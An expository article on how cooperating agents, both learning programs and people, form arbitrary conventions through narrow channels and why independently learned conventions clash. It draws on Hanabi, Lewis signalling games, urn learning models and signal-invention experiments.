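# How cooperating agents form conventions through narrow channels, and why equally good conventions clash

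## Cooperation through a narrow channel

Researchers in game theory, the philosophy of language and machine learning study how agents coordinate under limited communication. The agents, which may be people or computer programs, want the same outcome but hold different information. The channel between them is narrow, meaning that it carries less than they need to tell each other, because messages are few, penalized or restricted in form. The agents can do better than the channel seems to allow if they learn to read meaning into each other's choices. But many ways of reading those choices work equally well, and two agents who have each mastered a different one will misunderstand each other even though neither plays badly.

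Drivers both infer information from each other's actions and rely on shared conventions. In an example from *The Hanabi Challenge* by Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), a driver comes up to a line of stopped cars, cannot see past them, and works out that a pedestrian must be crossing, although nobody sent a message. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in the same place picks the same side. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered self-driving cars from several manufacturers that meet in unfamiliar traffic, and asked what training method the manufacturers could agree on beforehand so that their cars would cooperate.

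### Policies, conventions and partners

A game has a common payoff when all players receive the same score, so nobody can gain at a partner's expense. It has hidden information when at least one player knows something relevant that another does not. The players would have no facts to pass on without hidden information, and they would have reason to lie if their interests were opposed.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For every history of the agent's own observations and moves, the policy gives an action or a probability for each action. Alice's policy therefore cannot depend on something only Bob saw, unless a message or an action conveys it to her.

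A player can learn two kinds of information from a partner's action. Literal information, which many papers call grounded information, is what the action reveals under the rules alone, regardless of who took it or why. An implicit cue is anything further that the player infers from the fact that somebody chose the action. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a move from the card game Hanabi. One player points to a partner's card and says that it is green. The partner now knows that the card is green, and would know it even if the first player had picked the hint by rolling dice. If the two have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, the partner also learns that the card is playable. This second piece of knowledge depends on who gave the hint and why.

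An agreement of that kind is a convention, which is a regularity in how partners act and interpret actions. It works because both partners follow it, and another regularity would have worked as well. They don't need to have discussed it. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis and describes a convention as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Conventions tend to last because a player who departs from one alone does worse. But a newcomer who studies only the rules of the game cannot tell which convention a given pair follows.

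Researchers test for this dependence by breaking up teams. Take two teams that prepared separately, where team 1 has policy a₁ for the first seat and b₁ for the second, and team 2 has a₂ and b₂. Write J(a, b) for the average score when a and b play together. Team 1's self-play score is J(a₁, b₁), the score it gets with the partners it trained with. The cross-play score of the two teams, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) define it in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, is the average over the two mixed pairs:

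½ [ J(a₁, b₂) + J(a₂, b₁) ]

If self-play scores are much higher than cross-play scores, the teams rely on conventions that outsiders do not share. A small difference does not by itself show that the teams play well, since teams that all play badly in the same way also show a small difference. The cross-play score is the one that matters to somebody who will meet strangers. Hu and colleagues named the task it measures zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with an independently prepared partner at the first meeting, without prior agreement on a policy. The two sides may agree in advance on a general method for preparing their agents, but not on what a particular signal will mean.

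### The light-bulb game

Hu and colleagues (2021) devised a game small enough to work through completely. It also goes by the name Cat and Dog, and Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, set out its rules in detail. A wall separates Alice from Bob. On Alice's side there is a cat or a dog, with equal chances, and only she can see which. She moves first and does exactly one of four things:

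- She switches on a light bulb on Bob's side, which is free.
- She leaves the bulb off, which is also free.
- She removes the wall, which costs 5 and lets Bob see the animal.
- She quits, which ends the game at once with a payoff of 1.

If Alice hasn't quit, Bob then sees the state of the bulb, and he also sees the animal if the wall is gone. He can quit for 0.5 or guess the animal, which pays 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, and every payoff in the game is joint.

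Removing the wall gives Bob literal information. He sees a cat and answers "cat", and the pair nets −5 + 10 = 5, regardless of who Alice is or what she had in mind. But under the rules, Bob learns from a lit bulb only that it is lit, so anything he concludes from it about the animal is an implicit cue.

The bulb is ideal as a code, though, because it has two states for the two animals and using it doesn't reduce the payoff. Alice can switch it on for a cat and leave it off for a dog, or do the reverse. Bob learns as much from "off" as from "on" because he knows that she could have pressed the switch. If he reads the bulb as she means it, he is right every time and the pair earns 10, the maximum payoff. The payoffs for every combination of code and reading are as follows.

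| | Bob reads on as cat, off as dog | Bob reads on as dog, off as cat |
|---|---|---|
| Alice lights the bulb for a cat | 10 | −10 |
| Alice lights the bulb for a dog | −10 | 10 |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 | 5 |
| Alice quits | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one team has settled on the first code and another on the second. Each team scores 10 in self-play, but their cross-play score is −10, the worst a pair can get without also spending points on the wall. A blind guess would be right half the time and average 0. Bob does worse in the mixed pair because his partner's signal carries all the information he needs, but he takes it to mean the opposite, so he is wrong in every game.

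The fault lies in the pairing of this Alice with this Bob, and it would be hard to blame either one. Their policies each earn the maximum score of 10 with their usual partners, so further practice within each team would not help.

Suppose Alice meets a Bob drawn at random from a large population, half of whom use each code. The bulb brings 10 half the time and −10 the other half, so it is worth 0 on average, less than she would get by quitting. Removing the wall brings 5 whichever code Bob uses. More generally, if Alice thinks that Bob shares her code with probability p and will act on what he reads, the bulb is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds 5 only when p is greater than 3/4. By a similar calculation, Bob should guess from the bulb alone only if he is more than 52.5 per cent sure of the animal, and should otherwise take his 0.5.

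Whether showing the animal is the right choice for strangers therefore depends on whether they have any reason to expect one code over the other. The rules give them none, because swapping the words "cat" and "dog" throughout leaves the game unchanged. A reason would have to come from outside the game, for instance from a shared habit of treating a light as a warning and a dog as the thing to warn about, and Alice would need to believe that more than three in four strangers have the same habit. Even so, Hu and colleagues (2021) found that agents that learn by self-play settle on one code or the other, and Hayler and colleagues saw several leading language models signal with the bulb when they could have shown the animal.

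The case for the safe option also depends on the players meeting only once. Hayler and colleagues built a ten-round version, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the bulb, in which revealing the answer every time brings 50 in total. A pair could instead risk a signal in the first round, for an average of 0, see from the payoff whether the guess was right, and use what they learned in the remaining nine rounds, for an average total of 90. In a single round there is no earlier outcome to learn from, so players who could not talk beforehand get 5 points less from the safe option than they would have got with a shared code.

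### Hanabi

In the light-bulb game, the players can always give up some of their reward to be certain. Most research on conventions among learning agents uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players don't have that option. Hanabi was designed by Antoine Bauza of France and won the 2013 Spiel des Jahres, a German prize for tabletop games. It takes two to five players, and researchers most often study the two-player version, which is the simplest.

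The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three cards of rank 1, two each of ranks 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, so a perfect game puts 25 cards on the table. The two players, Alice and Bob, each hold five cards facing outwards, so they see each other's cards but not their own. They share eight information tokens and three lives. On each turn a player must take one of three actions.

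- **Give a hint.** This costs one information token. The player names one colour or one rank and points to all the partner's cards that match it. Bauza's rule sheet for *Hanabi* insists on completeness: a player who mentions green must point to every green card. In the version that researchers use, at least one card must match.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers one token, and the player draws a replacement. Nobody may discard while all eight tokens are available.
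- **Play a card.** If it is the next in its colour, it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the pair loses a life. Either way the player draws a replacement. Completing a stack with a 5 recovers a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the pair loses its third life, or after the deck runs out and each player has taken one more turn.

Discarding is dangerous because it can permanently lower the score the team can reach. There is only one copy of each 5, so a player who discards one loses the team a point. In a position that Bard and colleagues describe, both green 2s have been discarded, so the team can no longer play any green card above the 1 and loses four points.

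Researchers score a lost game in two ways. Under the published rules, a pair loses the game when it loses its third life, and Bard and colleagues score this as zero. Much of the earlier research instead counted the cards on the stacks at that moment, and so does *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020). Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, call the first score strict and the second partial. The two scores are the same in every game that does not end with the loss of the third life. A pair that loses its third life with 18 cards on the stacks gets a strict score of 0 and a partial score of 18.

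The choice of scoring rule also changes which plays are sensible. If this pair has one life and one turn left, a player with a card that may or may not fit loses nothing by trying it under partial scoring. Under strict scoring, the attempt risks 18 points to gain one, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 18 in 19, or about 95 per cent. Players who rely heavily on implicit cues therefore risk far more points under strict scoring, and averages from papers that use different scoring rules are not directly comparable.

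Bard and colleagues calculate that a pair can give at most 29 hints in a game with a perfect score. Each hint uses one token, and the players start with eight. They can regain tokens by discarding, but a perfect score requires playing 25 of the 50 cards, which leaves 25. Eight of these stay in the players' hands, because when the last card is drawn they hold ten cards between them and have one turn each, so they can play only two more. That leaves 17 useful discards. Completing a stack also returns a token, but the fifth stack ends the game, so only four of these tokens can be used. The total is 8 + 17 + 4 = 29.

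In *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, Grooten, Wemmenhove and colleagues (2022) prove that a perfect game of Hanabi lasts at most 71 turns. A game of that length has 25 plays, 17 discards and 29 hints. Games can last up to 89 turns, which leaves room for more hints, but a pair that gives more than 29 can no longer reach a perfect score.

The pair has to cover 25 cards with 29 hints, but each card has both a colour and a rank, and each hint names only one or the other. Describing every card fully would take 50 hints if each hint picked out a single card. A hint can pick out several cards at once, though, and it also tells the partner that none of the remaining cards match. Players can learn more by counting cards. Someone who sees the only red 5 in a partner's hand knows that a card of their own, once marked as a 5, is not red. A full description is also often unnecessary, because a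 1 of any colour can be played at the start of the game. But hints must also protect cards that are not yet playable, such as the 5s, and every hint takes up a turn. Bard and colleagues conclude that literal information alone cannot fully identify all the cards that the pair wants to play.

Players compensate for the limited hints with implicit cues. In a four-player position that Bard and colleagues analyse, one player holds a red 1 that is ready to play and a yellow 1 that is not. A teammate can point to the playable card alone by naming red, whereas naming the rank would point to both. The holder is not told the red card's rank, but can reason that nobody would use a token on it without a purpose, and play it. The holder may even infer from the choice of colour over rank that the hand contains another 1 that is not playable.

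Regular partners turn such reasoning into standing rules. The 2020 paper on ad-hoc cooperation gives two examples: hints should point to playable cards where possible, and players should discard cards they know nothing about, starting with the oldest. Under the second rule, Alice knows which card Bob will discard next, so she only needs to use a token to save it if it is valuable.

These rules can clash in the same way as the light codes. One pair might name a colour to mean "play this" and a rank to mean "keep this", while another pair does the opposite. If Alice, from the second pair, plays with Bob, from the first, and sees that he is about to discard the green 5, she will say "green" to save it, and he will play it. Unless the green stack has already reached 4, they lose a life and the only green 5 in the deck.

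## How arbitrary signals acquire meaning, from 1960

Two Hanabi players can avoid a clash over colour hints by talking before the game, but people could not have settled the meanings of their first words this way, because they would have needed a language to talk in. Bertrand Russell illustrated the problem in 1921 by imagining "hitherto speechless elders" meeting to choose a word for cows. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted on similar grounds that talk of linguistic conventions explained anything. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis tried to answer Quine by explaining how conventions can exist without anyone having agreed to them. He built on *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the economist Thomas Schelling had studied how people coordinate when they cannot communicate.

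### Focal points

In an experiment, Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York City on a given day if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Any other place and hour would have worked if both friends had picked it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. People pick it because it stands out to them and they expect it to stand out to others.

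Lewis calls this property salience. A salient option is unique in some way that the players notice, expect each other to notice, and so on. It doesn't have to be the best option, and could even be uniquely bad. If several options are each unique in a different way, the players must also attach the same importance to those differences. Lewis reports that Schelling's subjects often did much better than chance on problems they had never seen before.

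People might pick the salient option simply because they have no better idea. If nobody has that tendency but everyone believes that the others do, each person still has a good reason to pick the salient option, and they meet because their expectations fit together.

A focal point makes success more likely but not certain. If 60 per cent of people choose the same meeting place, two people picked at random will both go there only 36 per cent of the time. In the light-bulb game, a code that came naturally to 60 per cent of people would still fall short of the three in four that Alice needs.

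### Lewis's definition of convention

Most coordination problems come up more than once. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, all local telephone calls used to cut off after three minutes. If both parties rang back, they blocked each other, and if both waited, nothing happened. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rang back and the other person waited. Lewis notes that having the recipient ring back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well.

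Precedent keeps such a rule going. People who have seen a solution work expect others to repeat it, which gives them a reason to repeat it themselves, and each repetition adds another precedent. They don't all need to have seen the same cases. A driver who has crossed the United States and seen everyone drive on the right can infer that an oncoming stranger has seen much the same.

Lewis's full definition concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. R is a convention if five conditions hold:

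1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
3. People have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. If all but one conform to R, everyone wants the last person to conform as well.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with R, would have the same support if all but one conformed to that instead.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Lewis's final definition is looser and allows occasional exceptions.

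The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts objections to nearly every part of this account. Margaret Gilbert rejects the demand for conformity because a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes that few of its members still observe. Gilbert and Andrei Marmor also think the conditions leave out an essential feature of conventions, that people ought to follow them. Robert Sugden and Peter Vanderschraaf would drop the fourth condition. In one of Sugden's examples, people fight for what they already hold and give way over what others hold. Each does well to follow that rule if the others do, but would be happier if the others always gave way.

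The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Seumas Miller denies that a convention needs an alternative. Tyler Burge accepts that it does but denies that people must know of one. He imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. In his view, its members still speak by convention. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the requirement of common knowledge.

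It is disputed whether a convention needs a population or can involve just one person. *Convention for One* (2026) describes a woman who takes a pill during the night and tips over the bottle to tell her later self that she has taken it. She could have used an upright bottle to mean the same thing. The paper argues that this is a convention between two stages of one person, but concedes that the argument won't persuade anyone who defines conventions as social.

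Several of these objections are weaker in games with a common payoff. Anyone who lowers the score by deviating alone lowers it for everyone, so the third and fourth conditions are met almost automatically. Common knowledge is a more serious problem because strangers lack it. If a convention can arise without common knowledge, partners can come to depend on a code that neither could describe or justify to a newcomer.

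### Counting the codes

Lewis applied the theory to meaning through a game with a sender and a receiver. In the best-known version, retold in The Philosophers' Magazine, a sexton sees whether the enemy is coming by land or sea and hangs one lantern or two. The colonists see only the lanterns and must prepare for one attack or the other. Both sides score 1 if the preparation suits the attack and 0 otherwise. This is the light-bulb game without the options of removing the wall or quitting.

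Suppose there are n equally likely states, n signals and n acts, with exactly one right act for each state. Sending a signal takes no effort, and the signals have no meaning at the start. To succeed every time, the sender must use a different signal for each state so that the receiver can tell the states apart. The sender has n signals to choose from for the first state, n − 1 for the second, and so on down to 1, which makes n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n! codes. For each code, the only reading that gets every state right is the code in reverse. So there are n! perfect pairings of a code with a reading, which Lewis called signalling systems. There are 2 of them with two states, 6 with three, 24 with four and more than 3.6 million with ten.

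Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, write the payoff of any pair as a sum. Let pᵢⱼ be 1 if the sender uses signal j in state i, and 0 otherwise. Let qⱼᵢ be 1 if the receiver answers signal j with the act for state i, and 0 otherwise. The average score is

(1/n) Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ

which is just the share of states in which the message gets through.

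Suppose the sender and the receiver have each learned a perfect system with somebody else, and each is equally likely to have learned any of the n! systems. For any given state, the sender's signal leads to the right act in (n − 1)! of the receiver's n! possible systems, because the other n − 1 signals can be matched with the other acts in any order. The chance of success in every state, and therefore the average score, is (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n. A receiver who ignored the signal and guessed would do equally well.

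With three states, all the cases fit in a small table. In this example, the sender uses A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3.

| Receiver takes A, B, C to mean | States that come out right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | all three | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | state 1 only | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | state 2 only | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | state 3 only | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | none | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | none | 0 |

The scores add up to 2, so the average over the 6 readings is 1/3. Any other code for the sender gives the same table with the letters changed. One pair in six communicates perfectly, and one in three fails every time. With more states, the chance of sharing a whole code falls to 1 in 24 for four states and 1 in 120 for five. The average number of states that come out right is exactly one, however many states there are.

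### Players who share no labels

Players who meet repeatedly can do better than this because they can refer to their shared history. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) worked out optimal play in repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences. They found that players' uncertainty about how a partner will respond limits how well the two can match their choices. Some later work on learning agents uses lever-pulling games with a similar structure.

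In a simple example of the argument, two people in separate rooms must press the same button, and after each round both learn which buttons they pressed. The buttons have no names, and each room shows them in a different random order. Neither person is designated as the leader. In the first round, they have no shared way to single out a button, so each can only choose at random.

With two buttons, two players match half the time. After a miss, each can tell the buttons apart as "mine" and "my partner's", but each label refers to a different button for each player. They miss again if both stay or both switch. If each stays with probability s, they match when exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s). This is highest when s is 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so their best strategy is for each to toss a coin every round until they match. On average they miss once before matching,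 and one pair in eight is still unmatched after three rounds.

With three buttons, the players match only a third of the time in the first round, but a miss is much more useful than it is with two. It leaves exactly one button that neither of them pressed, so both can choose that button in the second round and be certain to match. They therefore fail at most once, with probability 2/3. Over two rounds they expect 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 successes, compared with 1/2 + 3/4 = 5/4 for players with two buttons. The third button lowers the expected number of successes in a single round but raises the expected total over two or more.

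A successful match is also less ambiguous with three buttons than with two. The two that nobody pressed still look alike, so the only sure way to match again is to press the same one. With two buttons, the players can identify both the one they pressed and the one they didn't. Switching together every round would score as highly as staying, so they need a shared habit to choose between the two. Haller and Crawford's players use precedents as focal points, both to reach coordination and to keep it. In some of their examples, a player even risks a worse option in the current round, hoping to create a useful precedent.

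Signalling is easier in one respect, because the sender and receiver have different roles. In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues point out that the sender could pick an arbitrary code and stick to it while the receiver adapts. This works only if both know who is meant to lead, and the paper goes on to study learners who don't know even that.

### Learning with urns

In their model, agents choose each action with a probability proportional to the total reward it has brought so far, a simple rule from psychology and economics often called Roth–Erev learning. With two states, two signals and two acts, the rule amounts to drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In each round, the sender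 draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act on the ball. Both then put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

Suppose state 2 comes up first, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws 2. They have won by luck, so the sender adds an A to the urn for state 2, and the receiver adds a 2 to the urn for signal A.

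Then state 1 comes up. The sender's urn for this state still has one A and one B. If the sender draws A, the receiver will respond with act 1 only a third of the time, because the urn for A now has twice as many balls for act 2 as for act 1. If the sender draws B, the receiver will respond with act 1 half the time. By pairing A with state 2, the first win also made B the better signal for state 1, although nobody has yet used B successfully. Suppose the sender draws B and the receiver responds with act 1.

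In the third round, state 2 comes up again. The pair now wins with signal A with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and with signal B with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A win is therefore four times as likely to strengthen the emerging code as to weaken it. The table tracks the urns assuming the pair wins with A again.

| | Sender's urn, state 1 | Sender's urn, state 2 | Receiver's urn, signal A | Receiver's urn, signal B | Chance of winning next round |
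|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | one 1, one 2 | one 1, one 2 | 50.0% |
| After round 1 | 1 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | one 1, one 2 | 51.4% |
| After round 2 | 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | one 1, two 2s | two 1s, one 2 | 55.6% |
| After round 3 | 1 A, 2 B | 3 A, 1 B | one 1, three 2s | two 1s, one 2 | 58.7% |

The receiver's urns always hold the same four counts as the sender's, because every win adds a ball to each side. Call the sender's counts a and b for signals A and B in state 1, and c and d for A and B in state 2. The results of Argiento and colleagues then give the chance of winning the next round as

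½ + (ad − bc)² / [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

This is never below one half. It equals one half only when ad = bc, which means the sender uses A in the same proportion in both states, so the signals carry no information. If ad is larger than bc, the pair leans towards using A for state 1, and if ad is smaller, towards using B for state 1.

Argiento and colleagues prove that the players cannot remain in the uninformative condition. The randomness of the draws ensures that a lean toward one code appears, and learning, on average, increases it. With probability 1, the share of rounds that the players win tends to 1. They are equally likely to end up with either code. If the urns start out uneven, the players still arrive at one of the two codes, but the chances are no longer equal.

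The learners don't have to reason about each other. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, remark that the learners may not even realize they are communicating. So a convention can arise without agreement or common knowledge, as Binmore and Moore's objection to Lewis requires. But the theorem is about the long run and doesn't give the number of rounds a pair will need.

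### Codes that stay imperfect

The result for two equally likely states does not carry over to larger games. With three states, the players can get stuck in what game theorists call partial pooling. The sender sends A in states 1 and 2, and either B or C in state 3. The receiver answers A with act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers B or C with act 3. They succeed every time in state 3 and half the time in the other two, so their score is 2/3.

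B and C are synonyms here, and it would be better to use one of them for state 2. But Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, show why the sender can't make the change alone. If the sender starts to use B for state 2, the receiver still takes it to mean state 3. Communication then fails every time in state 2, and the average falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The receiver also has no reason to read B differently as long as the sender uses it only in state 3. This mutual dependence keeps the players in a poor code, as it would in a good one.

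Argiento and colleagues had left open whether urn learners could end up with such an outcome. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved that they can, with positive probability, and described the possible outcomes for any number of states and signals. If lines connect each state to the signals that the players keep using for it, the states and signals form separate clusters. Each cluster contains either a single state, perhaps with several synonymous signals, or a single signal, perhaps shared by several states. If the states are equally likely, the success rate is the number of clusters divided by the number of states. The example above has two clusters for three states, so its success rate is 2/3.

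Barrett and Zollman simulated the urns to see how often this happens. They ran each game 1,000 times, for a million rounds each time, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was still below 80 per cent at the end. With three states 9.6 per cent of runs failed, with four 21.9 per cent, and with eight 59.4 per cent, though even the failed runs did better than chance.

Learners can get stuck with a code that only partly works, in large part because the learning rule never weakens a habit directly. Barrett and Zollman let learners forget in a game with eight states by adding two balls after each success and removing one after each failure. This raised the share of runs in the top band of success from 40.6 to 88.8 per cent.

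Unequal odds cause difficulties even with two states. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals* (2010), Skyrms considers a population in which state 1 occurs 90 per cent of the time. Receivers who ignore the signals and always perform act 1 are right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that half the senders always send one signal and half always send the other. A few newcomers who try to read the signals will be right only half the time, much less often than the receivers who ignore them. Strangers with perfect but unrelated codes have a similar problem. With n states, they still succeed with probability 1/n in each state, however common it is, so with two states they average 50 per cent, while a receiver who ignored the signals would get 90.

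Skyrms was working with replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Whether a population can escape from ignoring signals depends on how often its members try something else. Hofbauer and Huttegger added a small rate of random change, or mutation, to the model. Let p be the probability of the more common state, and let r be the receivers' mutation rate divided by the senders'. For small rates, the uninformative state is stable if

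r < 2(1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p + 2p²)

If the rates are equal, r is 1 and the condition holds when p is above about 0.789. Below that, almost every starting point leads to a good code. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, the condition never holds while both states are possible. When receivers experiment more, more of them respond to signals, so the occasional informative sender can succeed. A state can also be important even if it is rare. Skyrms points out that predators may seldom appear, but ignoring warnings about them is very dangerous for an animal.

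Mutation seems to help populations avoid partial pooling too. Skyrms reports simulations of the three-state game in which 4.7 per cent of populations ended in partial pooling without mutation, and none did with mutation rates of 1 or 0.1 per cent. In 1996 he had written that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty". He retracts this in the chapter, writing "I was wrong", but maintains that signalling can often arise spontaneously.

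### The dispute over salience

Lewis argued that salience can help people find a first solution, and that precedent then makes that solution salient, so they keep to it. Gilbert objects that salience by itself gives nobody a reason to act. Noticing that Grand Central Station stands out does not help me meet you unless I have reason to think you will go there because it stands out. In 1996, Skyrms asked how it becomes common knowledge that everyone will choose the salient option.

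Skyrms proposed instead that chance can select the convention. In the urn model, for example, both codes start exactly equal, and a few chance draws decide between them. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, likewise argues that evolution explains the emergence of simple signals better than rational choice does, but accepts that evolution sometimes produces only partial communication.

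Sugden replied that learning from experience also depends on salience. Suppose my partner has chosen the same option every time so far. I could expect my partner to keep choosing it, or to choose it until today and something else from tomorrow. Both rules fit everything I have seen. This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, which Goyal and Janssen applied to coordination in 1996. Scientists who extrapolate differently can learn from later observations who is right, but two players who extrapolate differently fail to coordinate, and what happens next depends on how each of them extrapolates from that failure. They have to solve a second coordination problem, about what counts as continuing in the same way, before their experience can help with the first.

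Lewis had anticipated this objection with the example of a dropped phone call. Yesterday I rang you, the line went dead, and I rang back. Today you rang me, and the line has gone dead again. Doing the same as yesterday could mean that I ring back, because I did so before, or that you do, because the original caller rang back. Lewis accepts that every precedent allows "innumerable alternative analogies", and that precedents would be worthless if people did not mostly notice the same ones.

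The urn model assumes this agreement by having both players sort the signals the same way in every round. If the sexton varied the number of lanterns while the colonists paid attention only to which window they hung in, no amount of reinforcement would produce a code. Sugden is therefore right that the players need a shared sense of similarity, though they don't need one of the codes to stand out, as Skyrms argues. Experiments can show how much people rely on shared similarity and how much they rely on a code that stands out.

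Chance and habit lead each pair of urn learners to a code, but pairs with different histories may learn different codes, which matters when strangers meet. Two pairs that start with even urns in the two-state game will settle on the same code half the time, so if they then swap partners, the new pairs will communicate successfully half the time on average. Drivers avoid this problem because they learn from overlapping traffic. Partners with no shared history can only hope that one code stands out to both of them.

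## Experiments with people who had to invent signals

An urn learner only repeats what has worked before, but people can also guess what a partner will notice, suggest a code, or work out what a signal must mean. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have studied these abilities by having people communicate with marks, letters or movements instead of words.

### Marks that fade

In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005), ten pairs played a video game with four connected rooms, each with a different icon on the floor. Players saw only the room they were in. They started each round in different rooms and had to end up in the same one, with at most one move each. Without communication, they would succeed half the time. Pairs gained 2 points for a win and lost 4 for a loss, so guessing would lose them a point per round on average.

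The players could not see or hear each other, but each could draw on a small pad with a stylus. The partner's screen showed only the pen's side-to-side movements, as a trace that drifted steadily downwards and soon faded. This made letters, numbers and most pictures useless.

Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average, though one of the nine needed repeated hints from the experimenter. In a later test, the other eight successful pairs averaged 22.5 points in five minutes with the pad and −16.5 without it.

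Early in the game, four pairs paused to tour the rooms together and agree on a sign for each. They finished in 15 to 48 minutes. The other successful pairs tried out signs and watched where the partner went, which took them 80 to 160 minutes. In the pair that failed, one player used the same sign for the current room and for the room to enter next, and ignored the partner's attempts to fix its meaning.

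The pairs ended up with different codes. One pair drew a dash for each corner of a room's icon, so three dashes meant the triangle room, and they used a single dash for the circle room. Another pair numbered the rooms from left to right and top to bottom and drew that many dashes, so one dash meant the triangle room and three meant the circle room. Galantucci did not mix the pairs, but if these two pairs had swapped partners, they would have confused the two rooms every time.

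An incomplete code could still be useful. Two pairs did well with signs that showed only whether a player was on the left or the right of the map, because they combined the sign with what they knew about the map and their own position. In a harder game with 16 rooms, a pair with shared signs for 14 rooms had not finished after 150 minutes, while a pair with signs for only seven finished in 62. The second pair had developed habits for dividing up the search and drew signs only when it mattered. Ten pairs are too few to show how common each kind of code is.

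### Letters that cost money

In *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, Selten and Warglien (2007) charged players for every letter, whereas Galantucci's players could draw as much as they liked. They paired 152 people and showed both partners the same geometric figures, such as a circle with a dot inside. Each player wrote a string of letters for each figure. In every round, the computer picked a sender and a figure. If both players had written the same string for that figure, each earned 10 units (20 euro cents). The sender paid 2 or 3 units per letter whether or not the strings matched. Both players then received feedback and could change their codes.

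Of the 19 pairs given two letters, and later three, five (26 per cent) had a common code at the end of 60 periods. Of the 57 pairs with up to six letters, 28 (49 per cent) had one. Two letters are enough for any code in principle, but players then have to use the order of the letters to convey meaning, and Selten and Warglien think people find such codes hard to devise. The evidence is fairly weak, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100.

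Pairs agreed more often when one player made most of the changes. Suppose Alice writes R for a circle and S for a triangle, and Bob does the reverse. If both copy the other's code after a failure, they swap codes and fail again, but they match if only Bob changes. Argiento and colleagues suggested that one player should stick to a code while the other adapts. This seems to help people too, although nobody told these players who should lead.

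In one version, Selten and Warglien put the players into new pairs for a second session, in which each of 36 new figures came up only once. Five of the 17 pairs used a simple grammar, with one part of the string for each feature of a figure, always in the same order. These pairs could name figures they had never seen, and earned 635 units on average, compared with 211 for the other pairs. The grammar may not account for the whole difference, because pairs that were good at coordinating may also have been more likely to develop one.

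### How a movement becomes a signal

People who receive a drawing or a string of letters know that it is a message. In ordinary life, people may first have to work out that an action is meant to communicate at all. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, designed a game in which players also had to solve this problem.

Each player moved a stick man around a box of four squares. Every square was red, blue, green or yellow, and the colours changed at random each round. Both players could see both boxes and all the movements, but only the colours in their own box. They scored a point if they finished on the same colour, which was always possible because the boxes had at least one colour in common. Stick men could only move between the centres of squares, so players could not trace letters. A pair's final score was its longest run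 of successful rounds.

Twelve pairs played for about 40 minutes. Seven learned to communicate and had runs of 14 to 83 successes, while none of the other five had a run longer than 7. In two of the successful pairs, one player invented a whole code and used it until the partner understood. According to interviews that Scott-Phillips and colleagues checked against records of the games, the other five successful pairs built up their codes gradually, in roughly the following way.

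1. Both players get into the habit of going to one colour, often red, whenever they have it. They are not communicating yet, but they score more often than by chance.
2. In some round, one player has no red. Instead of walking straight to a square, this player does something odd, such as going back and forth between two squares, to tell the partner that there is no red.
3. The partner expected a direct walk to red and notices the difference. The partner now picks another colour, even when red is available.
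4. After some failures, both players settle on the same second colour, for example blue.
5. Because the odd movement now regularly goes with blue, it comes to mean "blue" and no longer just "no red".
6. The players know by now that movements can be signals, and easily add signs for the other two colours.

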